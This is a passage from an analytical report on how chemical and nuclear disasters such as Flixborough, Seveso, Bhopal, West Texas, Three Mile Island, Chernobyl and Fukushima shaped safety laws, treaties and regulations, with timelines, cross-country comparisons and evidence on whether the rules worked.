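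The disaster did change how ministers presented the bill. When the House of Lords debated it on June 27, Lord Hughes explained that the government could use the bill's powers to license plants like the one at Flixborough (Hansard). A new Health and Safety Executive could refuse a license for an unsafe site even if the local council had approved the building. But these were only powers to make rules. The act's general duties on employers took effect on April 1, 1975, according to an annotated copy from Tendring District Council, but they did not specify what precautions the operator of a chemical plant had to take.

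Detailed rules for such plants took much longer. In 1967 and 1971, factory inspectors had publicly warned of the danger of a major accident. After Flixborough, the government set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which Process Engineering's *Risk management lessons from the past* calls the only major government action directly attributable to the disaster. In 1976, the committee recommended that operators identify major hazards, control them, and prepare for accidents. Regulations in 1982 required operators to notify the authorities of large stocks of dangerous substances. Rules on safety reports and emergency plans followed in 1984, ten years after the explosion.

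British officials postponed their planned hazard surveys when the European Commission, which drafts laws for what is now the European Union, announced that it would propose rules for all member states.

### Seveso

The European rules are named after an accident in July 1976, when a reactor at a chemical plant near the town of Seveso, north of Milan, overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. The cloud contaminated almost 2,000 hectares. More than 70,000 animals died, most of them slaughtered by the authorities to keep dioxin out of the food supply.

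The plant's owners took more than a week to confirm that the cloud contained dioxin, so the public and officials learned of the danger well after the company did. People also cannot see dioxin, and its effects may appear years later, qualities that Slovic associated with dread and unfamiliarity. This may explain why Seveso became better known than accidents that killed more people.

Debates in the European Parliament and among member governments led the Commission to begin drafting a directive, a law that member states must implement through their own legislation. The text was still at an informal stage in May 1978, according to Hansard's *Major Hazard Plants (European Community)*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979) appeared three years after the Seveso accident. It cited Seveso and Flixborough, as well as an explosion at Beek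 in the Netherlands and an accident at Manfredonia in Italy.

The proposal also included the economic argument that large differences between national rules distorted competition between manufacturers. Belgian and French law on dangerous factories dated back to a Napoleonic decree of 1810, Italy had many separate laws, and the Netherlands had begun to require detailed safety reports in 1977. A government that already had strict rules therefore had a reason to want the same rules elsewhere.

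Every member government had to agree, which took another three years. The directive required companies to take precautions against major accidents. Those with large quantities of especially dangerous substances also had to submit safety reports, prepare emergency plans and make sure people living nearby knew what to do in an accident. National governments had until January 1984 to apply it. Some existing plants had until 1989, 13 years after the accident, to complete a full safety report.

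Williams, who worked for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, attributes much of the directive's approach to British officials, who brought their advisory committee's ideas to the negotiations. He had a reason to emphasize their influence, but the dates make his account plausible. If he is right, Flixborough shaped the content of European law more than it shaped the British act that passed two months after the accident.

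Amending the directive was faster than creating it. Member states tightened the limits for some substances in 1987, a little over two years after Bhopal. In 1988, they greatly extended the rules on storage, two years after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse in Switzerland polluted the Rhine. A full replacement took longer. Williams expected one early in 1993, but member states did not adopt it until December 1996. They extended it in 2003, after an explosion at a fertilizer factory in Toulouse killed about 30 people.

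### Bhopal

Shortly after midnight on December 3, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate began to escape from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. Water had entered a storage tank and set off a reaction that heated the contents. The plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration system meant to keep the tank cool. A flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service, and a scrubber that should have neutralized it could not handle so much gas. The gas drifted over crowded neighborhoods at night, while residents slept, and reached more than 500,000 people.

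Nobody knows exactly how many people died. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and Indian authorities later paid compensation for more than 5,000. Campaigners and some researchers put the total above 15,000, including people who died of their injuries in later years.

The American chemical company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian subsidiary that ran the plant. Union Carbide has long maintained that an employee deliberately put water in the tank, whereas Indian investigators blamed poor maintenance and design. Sabotage would not explain why so many safety systems were unavailable that night.

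A leak killed a worker at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant in 1981. The next year, the local journalist Rajkumar Keswani warned in print that the plant could cause a catastrophe, and a team of the company's own engineers from the United States reported that it could have a serious toxic release. None of these warnings led to an effective law or a halt to production.

### Why the disaster changed American law

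Union Carbide made the same chemical at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. Members of Congress held a hearing there within two weeks of the disaster. Americans who might have regarded Bhopal as a foreign tragedy could now ask what would happen if the same gas escaped near their homes.

Union Carbide stopped making methyl isocyanate at Institute after the disaster, spent about $5 million on safety improvements, and resumed production in May 1985. On August 11, a tank there leaked a different chemical, aldicarb oxime. About 135 people went to the hospital, though nobody died. The company had installed a computer system to predict how escaping gas would spread, but had not programmed it for that chemical. Staff also took about 20 minutes to alert the emergency services.

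The leak undermined the argument that American plants were safe because American companies ran them better. Dillon and Tinsley found that a narrow escape often reassures people, but this leak alarmed them, probably because they had seen at Bhopal what a worse one could do. In the same year, a study for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted nearly 7,000 chemical accidents in the United States since 1980, with more than 135 deaths.

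Advocates already had a remedy to propose. Unions and environmental groups had campaigned for years for a "right to know" about dangerous chemicals, and several states and cities had passed right-to-know laws. Advocates could also attach their proposal to a bill renewing the taxes that paid for Superfund, the cleanup program Congress created after Love Canal. Those taxes expired in September 1985, and most members of Congress wanted to renew them.

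Congress added the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act to the Superfund renewal, and President Reagan signed it in October 1986, 432 days after the leak at Institute. The most disputed provision, which survived a very close House vote, required companies to publish their routine emissions. Routine emissions had little to do with sudden leaks, so this is a clear case of advocates using a disaster to pass a measure that went beyond responding to it.

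The act's main duties are about planning and information:

- States had to appoint emergency commissions and local planning committees. The committees, which include officials, firefighters, residents and companies, had to write emergency plans by October 1988.
- A company that stores more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance must tell the planners, and must report a serious release immediately.
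- Companies must give local fire departments and planners an annual inventory of their hazardous chemicals.
- Larger manufacturers must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The EPA publishes these reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The first ones were due on July 1, 1988.

A company can comply with all these duties and still run a dangerous plant. The act relied on local officials and residents to use the information to prepare for accidents, and perhaps to put pressure on companies.

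### What India enacted and what victims received

India legislated sooner than the United States. In March 1985, less than four months after the Bhopal disaster, Parliament gave the government the exclusive right to represent the victims in court. The Environment (Protection) Act followed in May 1986, five months before the American right-to-know law. It gave the central government wide powers to set standards, inspect plants and close them. Amendments to the Factories Act in 1987 required the operators of hazardous plants to prepare emergency plans and to tell workers and local people about the dangers. Rules on storing and importing hazardous chemicals came in 1989, and a 1991 act required companies to carry insurance to compensate accident victims.

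These laws went further than the American right-to-know act because they let officials order changes in how a plant operated, but enforcement was much weaker. When styrene gas leaked from a factory in Visakhapatnam in May 2020 and killed at least 12 people, the company had already admitted to operating without the required environmental clearance. In 2023, Parliament amended the 1986 act to replace prison terms for most violations with fines.

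The law on representing victims did not serve many of them well. The Indian government first sued Union Carbide in New York, but in 1986 a federal judge sent the case to India. In 1989, the government settled for $470 million, about a seventh of the $3.3 billion it had claimed. That averages a little over $800 for each of the roughly 570,000 successful claims, before interest. Most of the injured waited years for their first payment.

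In 2010, a Bhopal court convicted seven former managers of the Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman at the time of the disaster, left India on bail in December 1984 and never stood trial. The Supreme Court of India refused in 2023 to reopen the settlement. Contractors did not remove 337 tons of toxic waste from the abandoned plant until January 2025, and the soil and groundwater remain polluted.

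The country with almost all of the victims passed laws first, but it enforced them poorly and paid the victims little. Companies largely obeyed the later American law, partly because residents, journalists and local officials could see which companies had failed to report.

### From disclosure to prevention

Congress took up accident prevention in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, almost six years after Bhopal. A year earlier, an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers. The amendments created a Chemical Safety Board, modeled on the NTSB, though it did not begin work until 1998. They also gave companies that handle extremely hazardous substances a general duty to operate safely.

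Congress told two agencies to write more detailed rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers, published its standard in 1992. The EPA had until November 1993 to issue rules protecting the surrounding public, but issued them in June 1996. Companies then had three years to comply, so these prevention duties began to apply in June 1999, more than 14 years after Bhopal.

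The EPA's Risk Management Program rules now cover nearly 12,000 sites. A company must work out the worst accident that could happen, review its past accidents and coordinate with local emergency services. Requirements for maintenance, training and hazard analysis are strictest for the most dangerous processes. The company then submits a summary of its plan to the EPA. In 1999, Congress restricted public access to the worst-case scenarios because security officials feared that terrorists would use them. People can still read them in government reading rooms, but not on the EPA's website.

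### West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer warehouse in the town of West, Texas, detonated about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed fifteen people, twelve of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It also wrecked nearby homes, schools and a nursing home.

Congress passed no new safety law in response, although Texas adopted storage rules for ammonium nitrate in 2015. At the federal level, President Obama issued an executive order 106 days after the explosion, telling agencies to improve safety at chemical facilities. The EPA used its authority under the 1990 law to write stronger rules, and published them on January 13, 2017, a week before Obama left office.

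The rules required independent audits and root-cause analyses after accidents, more coordination with local responders, and more information for the public. Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills also had to consider safer technologies. But the EPA did not add ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded, to its list of regulated substances, so the main reform after the disaster would not have covered it. Federal investigators had concluded in 2016 that someone set the fire deliberately, and industry groups cited this finding when they asked the new administration to reconsider the rules.

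The Trump administration first tried to postpone the rules until 2019. A federal appeals court struck down the delay on August 17, 2018, according to EPA. The agency then went through the full rulemaking process and repealed most of the prevention requirements in December 2019. The main ones never took effect because companies had until 2021 to comply.

Under President Biden, the agency restored many of them and added others in a rule published in March 2024. All refineries and chemical plants with the most dangerous processes had to analyze safer alternatives. About 660 facilities also had to adopt at least one physical safeguard or an equivalent. These were plants close to one another, refineries that used hydrofluoric acid, and plants that had recently had an accident. Most of the new duties were to begin on May 10, 2027, more than 14 years after the explosion at West.

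The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider this rule too. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in February 2026, would end the duty to adopt safeguards and require an analysis of safer technology only for new processes. A facility would generally need an independent audit after two accidents in five years instead of one, and EPA is also considering dropping the audit requirement. The agency expects the proposal to save companies at least $235 million a year.

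Two serious accidents in May 2026 renewed criticism of the EPA's proposal to reduce oversight. Scientific American's *Back-to-Back Chemical Accidents Raise Alarm over EPA Push to Reduce Oversight* describes one in which a tank holding about 7,000 gallons began to overheat at an aerospace plant in southern California. The EPA did not withdraw the proposal after the accidents. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule by the end of the year.

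Darya Minovi, who has campaigned for stronger rules for six years, compares the process to a "never-ending game of ping pong" (Minovi (2026), in *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*). Such reversals are possible because the law requires a new administration to explain its reasons and consider those who relied on the old rule, but not to prove that the new rule is better. Long compliance periods also help opponents, who can repeal a requirement before companies have spent money to meet it.

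The statute behind these rules has proved more durable. No administration since 1990 could on its own abolish the duty to have a prevention program, and the core of the 1996 rule has survived. Passing a statute after the West explosion would have been harder than issuing a regulation, but undoing it would have required another vote in Congress.

### Evidence that chemical safety law works

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known success. Manufacturers' reported releases of the chemicals on its original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Some executives responded before the public did. In 1988, after seeing the first figures, the head of Monsanto promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90 percent.

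The economist James Hamilton found that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA released the first data in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later showed that the companies whose share prices had fallen most then cut their emissions more than other firms in their industries. This is fairly good evidence that publicity itself had an effect, because the companies being compared were all subject to the same law.

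It is less clear how much pollution fell. Companies estimate most of their own figures and can report a decline just by changing their method. When Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's monitors, the readings did not always show the same reductions. Tighter pollution limits in the 1990s also contributed to the decline. More importantly, the inventory mostly measures routine pollution, so a plant can halve its daily emissions and remain just as likely to have an accident like Bhopal.

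Accident counts are closer to what the laws were meant to change, but they are harder to interpret. In its 2026 proposal, the EPA reports that accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of facilities also fell slightly, so the accident rate fell by about 40 percent. The agency attributes these counts to all facilities in one place and to only those with the most dangerous processes in another, so it is unclear which group they describe.

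The 2017 and 2024 rules cannot account for much of this decline, because most of their prevention duties were not in force. The EPA argues that the older program was therefore already working. That may be true, but the figures do not show what would have happened without it, and the latest evidence suggests otherwise. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (Gross, 2026) reports that an environmental group counted 83 accidents in 2021 and 131 in 2025. The group may have used different criteria, since Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* describes the group's count as covering releases that injured or killed people.

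Underreporting is a problem in Europe as well. By 1992, officials believed that companies had failed to report many major accidents during the Seveso directive's first ten years, so any early trend in the official figures would be unreliable.

One possible comparison is with states such as New Jersey, which has long required some plants to consider safer technology. In 2019, the EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and used this to justify repeal. Three years later, under a different administration, it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The second reading is more convincing, but it also means that New Jersey's record is not evidence that the rules work.

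The dispute over the 2024 rule is partly about how to treat the most dangerous plants. The rule's strictest requirements would cover about 660 facilities. These made up less than 6 percent of all facilities but had 27 percent of the accidents that affected people or property outside a facility between 2014 and 2023. The EPA now emphasizes that most such accidents happened at facilities those requirements would not cover. Still, the rule seems to have targeted roughly the right places, whatever the merits of the safeguards it required.

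The agency also calculates that the safeguards would have to prevent at least 60 percent of the accident costs at these facilities to be worth their price. Those costs averaged $278 million a year, but the figure leaves out some kinds of harm and comes from a decade in which no American plant had an accident on the scale of Bhopal. Data from that decade contain almost no information about whether a rule makes a catastrophe less likely, though they can help estimate whether it saves money in a typical year.

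## Nuclear accidents

Three nuclear power plant accidents have drawn worldwide attention, at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Dozens of governments had to react to each one, so researchers can compare how countries responded to the same event. Within a year of the Fukushima accident, for example, Germany had passed a law to close all its reactors, while the American regulator had approved the first new ones in more than thirty years.

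| Accident | Law, treaty or rule | Time to law | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979 | US: emergency planning rule, August 19, 1980, but no major statute | 510 days | 76 days |
| Chernobyl, April 26, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 26, 1986 | 153 days | 31 days and 153 days |
| Chernobyl | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 17, 1994 | 2,974 days | 860 days |
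| Fukushima, March 11, 2011 | Germany: phase-out law, July 31, 2011 | 142 days | 6 days, with the last closures in April 2023 |
| Fukushima | Japan: act creating a new regulator, June 20, 2012 | 467 days | 91 days |

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the main water pumps failed at one of the two reactors on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes what followed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated it was closed. The operators did not know that coolant was escaping, so they cut back the flow of emergency water, and part of the core melted. About 2 million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem of extra radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Later studies found no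 detectable effect on anyone's health.

A sequence similar to the one at Three Mile Island had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but an operator stopped the leak by closing another valve. In *Three Mile Island*, J. Samuel Walker (2004) recounts that neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC effectively warned other plants. Both had also received an engineer's draft report on how operators could misread the water level, but neither pursued it. Walker was the NRC's historian, but his account is critical of the agency.

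The Three Mile Island accident made Americans more doubtful about nuclear power without turning most of them against it. In a New York Times–CBS poll taken a week later, 46 percent approved of building more plants, compared with 69 percent in 1977. But in a Gallup poll that week, 65 percent opposed closing all operating reactors.

President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its report that October, the commission blamed shallow training, confusing control rooms, and a habit of focusing on equipment and neglecting the people who ran it. A proposal to stop issuing construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commissioners.

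The NRC installed direct telephone lines to every plant, expanded a program that stationed inspectors at plants full time, and created an office to study faults like the one at Davis-Besse. It also tightened licensing for senior operators and made more use of simulators in training.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's most controversial new rule, issued in August 1980, denied an operating license to any new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. The nuclear industry feared that a state or county could block a plant simply by refusing to help write its emergency plan. This happened on Long Island, where Suffolk County refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant. The plant cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation.

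Congress did much less. Three times in July 1979, the Senate narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC write emergency plans for uncooperative states. *Public Law 96-295* (U.S. Congress, 1980) mainly authorized the NRC's budget, although the agency's legal director told colleagues that it also made "a number of substantive changes" to the law (Shapar, 1980, in *Public Law 96-295, the NRC's FY 1980 Authorization Act*). One of these raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. The NRC had fined the plant's owner $155,000 for 148 violations; without the limits then in force, the fine would have been $725,000. In December 1980, the *Nuclear Safety Research, Development, and Demonstration Act of 1980* (U.S. Congress, 1980) funded safety research, on the assumption that the country would go on using nuclear power.

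Birkland stresses invisible damage and polarized debate as reasons for the weak legislative response, but two others also seem important. The NRC could make most of the changes under its existing powers. Oil prices were also rising and drivers worried about gasoline supplies that summer, so Carter could say that the country did not "have the luxury of abandoning nuclear power".

Utility executives realized after the Three Mile Island accident that a serious accident at one plant could ruin all of them, and they wanted to limit the government's role in managing their plants. So they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which began work in January 1980, nine months after the accident. The institute inspects and rates plants, and relies on what one scholar called "management by embarrassment". After the NRC found operators asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania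 in 1987, the institute successfully pressed the owner's board to replace its senior executives.

Walker reports that emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' exposure to radiation all declined after the mid-1980s. The NRC and the institute were both pressing for improvement at the time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Utilities stopped ordering new plants, but orders had already been weak since the mid-1970s, when electricity demand began to fall short of their expectations. They finished many of the plants already under construction, and the number of operating reactors in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 by 1990.

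### The same accident in Sweden

Three Mile Island had a larger formal effect in Sweden than in the United States. NTI's *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-Out* explains that Sweden's Center Party had opposed nuclear power since 1973 and left a coalition government over the issue in 1978. The Social Democrats, the largest party, supported nuclear power, but many of their voters did not. Their leader, Olof Palme, had long resisted a referendum, but on April 4, 1979, one week after the accident, he announced his support for one. The other parties agreed within hours, according to an account of the decision quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *April 4, 1979* (2026).

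The Swedish political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt studied Palme's reversal to test the idea that an outside shock changes policy by changing what people believe. He concluded that party strategy explained the reversal better. A referendum held after that September's election would keep nuclear power from dominating the campaign and splitting the Social Democrats. The party still narrowly lost the election.

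Voters chose among three proposals in March 1980. *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026) points out that all three included an eventual phase-out. The most restrictive, which would have closed every reactor within ten years, won 39 percent. The other two won 58 percent between them, and both allowed Sweden to finish its construction program first. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, and the number in operation rose from six to twelve by 1985.

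The Three Mile Island accident led Sweden to promise to phase out nuclear power, though it continued to build reactors. Neighboring Denmark, which had no nuclear plants, decided in 1985 not to build any. Austrians had voted in November 1978, before the accident, not to open a finished plant, by a margin of less than one percentage point.

### Chernobyl and the conventions

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded and burned at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The accident killed about 30 people within months and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government kept quiet about it until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout on their shoes.

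Exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards. The first was the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. According to Flakus and Johnson, two IAEA officials, it applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people in another country. The country where the accident happens must promptly tell the countries at risk what kind of accident it was and when and where it occurred. The second treaty sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident. Other countries must quickly say whether they can help, but they do not have to do so.

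Negotiators could move so fast partly because experts had already done much of the thinking. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a binding agreement after Three Mile Island. Other governments thought this would take too long, so experts instead wrote voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985. The IAEA's board took up the question again on May 21, 1986, less than four weeks after the explosion, and the new conventions soon replaced the guidelines. Chatham House recommends a similar sequence for AI.

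The conventions also placed few demands on governments, since neither required them to change how they designed or ran reactors. Countries that wanted nuclear power had a reason to agree too. At the IAEA's special session that September, Indonesia's delegate said that the accident had dealt nuclear energy a "near-fatal blow" and that the industry's future was at stake.

The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, but it depends on governments being willing to admit accidents. In autumn 2017, a cloud of radioactive ruthenium spread over Europe. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source.

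#### Why reactor safety took eight years

Binding international rules on the safety of planes and ships had existed for decades, but governments regarded reactor safety as a domestic matter because a reactor stays in one country. Chernobyl weakened that argument without producing a treaty on reactor safety. In September 1991, an IAEA conference called for a common international approach, and a group of experts began work the next year. *New Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a legal note on the resulting treaty, connects it to the fall of communism, which drew attention to the risks of aging reactors in the former Soviet bloc.

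The experts needed seven meetings to agree on a text, which 84 countries adopted without a vote in June 1994. Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety* lists its main duties. Each country must have safety laws, a licensing system, inspections and tested emergency plans. It must also report regularly to the other parties, whose experts review the report. If a country cannot bring an old reactor up to standard, it should plan to close it "as soon as practically possible", but may consider its energy needs and the economic effects.

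The negotiators wanted a treaty with an "incentive character", meaning that countries would improve under pressure from their peers. The treaty contains no penalties. NTI counts 95 ratifications. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required upgrades to existing plants where reasonably practicable. The parties could not agree on it and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2015, so countries had again agreed quickly after a crisis only when the document demanded little of them.

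Distance from Chernobyl was a poor guide to how countries reacted. In 1987, about 80 percent of Italian voters supported limits on nuclear power, and Italy closed its last plants by 1990. Neighboring France kept building reactors. Research on protest in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland found that objective conditions explained little of how people reacted. How politicians and movements interpreted the accident mattered more.

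### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the cores of three reactors melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation, but more than 2,000 people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.

Four days later, German Chancellor Angela Merkel announced the temporary closure of the country's seven oldest reactors. Her government had extended the lives of Germany's plants by an average of twelve years three months earlier. It now asked two panels for advice. The panel of reactor specialists found no technical reason to close the plants immediately, while an ethics commission, which included church leaders and social scientists, recommended ending nuclear power within a decade. On June 30, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the last reactor by the end of 2022.

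After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan did not pass a law to phase out nuclear power. But its reactors shut down one by one for routine inspections, and local governments would not consent to restart them, so by May 2012 none was running. Parliament replaced the old regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. Every reactor had to meet the new agency's stricter standards before restarting. In September 2012, the government proposed to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but three months later it lost an election to the party that had built up the industry.

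In June 2011 Italians voted again on nuclear power, and about 94 percent of voters rejected the Berlusconi government's plan to build new plants. Opponents had collected the signatures for the referendum before the Fukushima accident. The accident may have helped them reach the required turnout of more than half the electorate, which no such referendum had managed since 1995. Nuclear power was not the only reason to turn out, since Italians were also voting on water privatization and Berlusconi's protection from prosecution.

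The United States passed no major law after the Fukushima accident. In February 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed two new reactors in Georgia. The next month, it ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators and to install better instruments for spent fuel pools. In 2019, the commission voted 3 to 2 not to require plants to have protection against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks. France also kept its plants open, and it added backup power supplies and an emergency response force.

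### Why the responses differed

Public opinion shifted in many countries after the Fukushima accident, so a shift in opinion alone cannot explain why so few changed their nuclear policy. In the weeks after the accident, the polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed about 34,000 people in 47 countries. Support for nuclear power had fallen from 57 to 49 percent worldwide and from 62 to 39 percent in Japan. However, the earlier figures relied on people's recollections of their previous opinions, and memory is unreliable. A Swiss study that surveyed the same 463 people before and after the accident found only a moderate change. Those who had trusted the industry beforehand mostly remained more favorable to nuclear power.

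Jan Goebel and colleagues used long-running surveys to compare Germany, Switzerland and Britain. They found that Germans became significantly more worried about the environment and more likely to support the Green Party. In the other two countries, support for the Greens rose only among people who lived near reactors. Germans' worries declined after the government closed the oldest plants.

Dependence on nuclear power also explains less than one might expect.

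| Country | Nuclear share of electricity before Fukushima | Earlier policy | Response | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | About three-quarters | Broad support | Safety upgrades, then a target of 50 percent | Target dropped in 2023 |
| Belgium | About half | Phase-out law of 2003 | Timetable confirmed | Law repealed in 2025 |
| Switzerland | Nearly 40 percent | New plants planned | Ban on new plants | Government proposed lifting the ban in 2025 |
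| Japan | Nearly 30 percent | Expansion planned | New regulator, all reactors idle | 15 reactors restarted by January 2026 |
| Germany | About a quarter | Phase-out of 2002, postponed in 2010 | Exit by 2022 | Completed in 2023 |
| United States | A fifth | Broad support | Orders from the regulator | Owners plan to reopen closed plants |
| Italy | None | Return to nuclear planned | Rejected by referendum | Cabinet approved a draft law for a return in 2025 |

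Dependence on nuclear power does not alone explain which countries decided to phase it out. Belgium and Switzerland chose to leave despite being among the most dependent, while the United States, which relied on it much less, did not. The extreme cases are consistent with an effect of dependence, since Italy had no plants to close and France would have had to replace most of its electricity supply.

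Countries' earlier positions on nuclear power are a better guide to how they responded. Germany and Belgium had, or had recently had, phase-out laws passed by governments that included Green parties. In the United States and Britain, the main parties all supported nuclear power, so opponents had no large party to vote for. Switzerland is a partial exception because its government had been considering new plants, but the country also had an organized opposition that had forced several referendums.

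Elections helped determine the timing. Sixteen days after the Fukushima accident, Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years, held a state election. According to leaked minutes, her economy minister told business leaders that the election was behind the sudden closures, though he said the minutes were wrong. The Greens doubled their vote and took over the state government. Merkel, like Palme in 1979, reversed a long-held position when voters could switch to a rival party.

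An election has less effect when no serious rival opposes the technology. Nuclear power hardly came up in the 2012 US presidential election. The French Socialists did promise, in an electoral pact with the Greens, to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50 percent. They put the target into law in 2015 but closed no reactors before leaving office in 2017.

Bettina Wittneben, whom Birkland cites on the different conclusions countries drew from Fukushima, compared Germany with Britain. She attributed their different responses to elections, a history of resistance, media coverage, confidence in renewable energy and a feeling of closeness to the Japanese. Two countries are too few to show how much each of these five factors contributed. The wider comparison best supports an explanation that combines organized opposition with a party that could win votes by representing it.

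### Two readings of Germany's decision

On one reading, Germany's phase-out was a considered choice that Fukushima only concluded. *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a Colorado College thesis, describes it as the result of four decades of struggle between two coalitions rather than an impulsive decision. Large protests against nuclear plants began in the 1970s, and the 2002 law would have closed the last reactor at about the same time as the 2011 law did. Merkel's extension was the departure from settled policy, and it had lasted only a few months.

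On the other reading, closing German nuclear plants after Fukushima was an overreaction in Maor's sense, because the social costs exceeded the benefits. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on German power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures, and found that coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2022 article put the cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They argue that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

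The two readings differ partly because they compare the decision with different alternatives. The 2011 law changed little from the 2002 law except that several reactors closed sooner, but compared with the extension, it removed a large source of low-carbon electricity while coal plants were still running. Supporters reply that the exit helped build political support for wind and solar power. Over the next decade, these grew by more than enough to replace the lost nuclear output, but Germany would have burned less coal if it had also kept the reactors.

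Some members of the ethics commission defended the choice on different grounds. They thought that a society should not accept the risk of a catastrophe with no clear limit, however low the probability. An estimate of average annual deaths cannot settle whether they were right, but it does show the harm the choice caused, mostly to people who breathed the pollution and probably never connected it with Fukushima.

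In Japan, the idle reactors may also have led to deaths. Utilities imported more fuel and raised their prices, so people used less heating. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Some of these deaths were probably hard to avoid because Japan, unlike Germany, needed to check its reactors after a disaster that had exposed weak regulation.

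### How long the decisions lasted

Sweden has gone longer than any other country without keeping a promise to phase out nuclear power. When its deadline arrived in 2010, ten of its twelve reactors were still running. That June, parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow replacements. *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017) describes a new period of restriction after a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 2014. Owners closed four more reactors between 2015 and 2020, mostly because the reactors were losing money. The center-right coalition that won in 2022 then removed the legal limit on the number of reactors and offered state support for new ones, which the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish research institute, calls a "bold reversal".

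Other countries have followed since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas expensive and insecure. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Japan dropped its official aim of reducing its dependence on nuclear power the same year. In January 2026, the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at a different plant, its first restart since the accident. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, is also due to reopen. Its owner announced in 2024 that Microsoft would buy the electricity.

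A phase-out has proved easy to reverse while the reactors still exist, but much harder once their owners have begun dismantling them. Germany delayed its final closures by three and a half months during the energy crisis, then shut down its last three reactors in April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but companies have been dismantling the plants and show little interest in running them again. Austria has banned nuclear power since 1978, and its only plant never opened.

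New safety institutions have generally lasted longer than promises to close plants. The American industry's institute still inspects reactors more than forty years after Three Mile Island, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors faster. In Japan, the Nuclear Regulation Authority has outlasted both the government that created it and the proposal to end nuclear power. In November 2024, it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because an active fault might run beneath the reactor.

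## Why some disasters change the law and others do not

Germany and the United States drew different conclusions from Fukushima, and much of the difference came from their party politics. A single country can also respond differently to similar accidents. In the United States, an oil spill in 1989 led to a major law, while one almost twenty times larger in 2010 led to no comparable law on safety.

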